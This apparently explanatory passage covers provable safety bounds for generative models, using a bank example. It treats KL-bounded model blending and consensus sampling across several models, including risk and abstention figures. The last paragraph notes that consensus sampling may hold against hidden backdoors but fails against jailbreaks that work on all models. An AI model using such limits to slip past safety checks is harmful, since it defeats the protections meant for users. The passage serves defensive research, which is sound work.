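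The bank could use a model trained only on banking text as the safe one, but the main version of the guarantee is weak for rare events. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the safe model would give an out-of-scope response once in a million times and the total budget is 1 in natural logarithms, the blended model could still give one almost 10% of the time. He and colleagues also prove a version that limits the largest ratio instead of the average. With the same budget, that version would allow fewer than three out-of-scope responses in a million.

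*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that uses several models and needs only some of them to be safe, without knowing which. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if the other models would also have written it. After rejecting R responses, it abstains. For every prompt and every set of unsafe responses, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest models. If the bank has three models, two of them would each leak on a given prompt once in 100,000 times, and R is 10, the system leaks on that prompt at most once in 10,000 times, counting all possible wordings of the leak.

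The method's drawback is abstention, because even good models seldom word a long answer the same way. If each round has a 10% chance of producing an accepted response, the system abstains 35% of the time after ten rounds. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to exclude models that appear unsafe for a particular task and proves a controllable limit on risk.

Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against hidden backdoors than against jailbreaks, because one jailbreak often works on many models. If a disguised question gets an answer from all three of the bank's models, even the safest model has a high risk on that prompt, so a bound of ten times its risk provides no useful limit.
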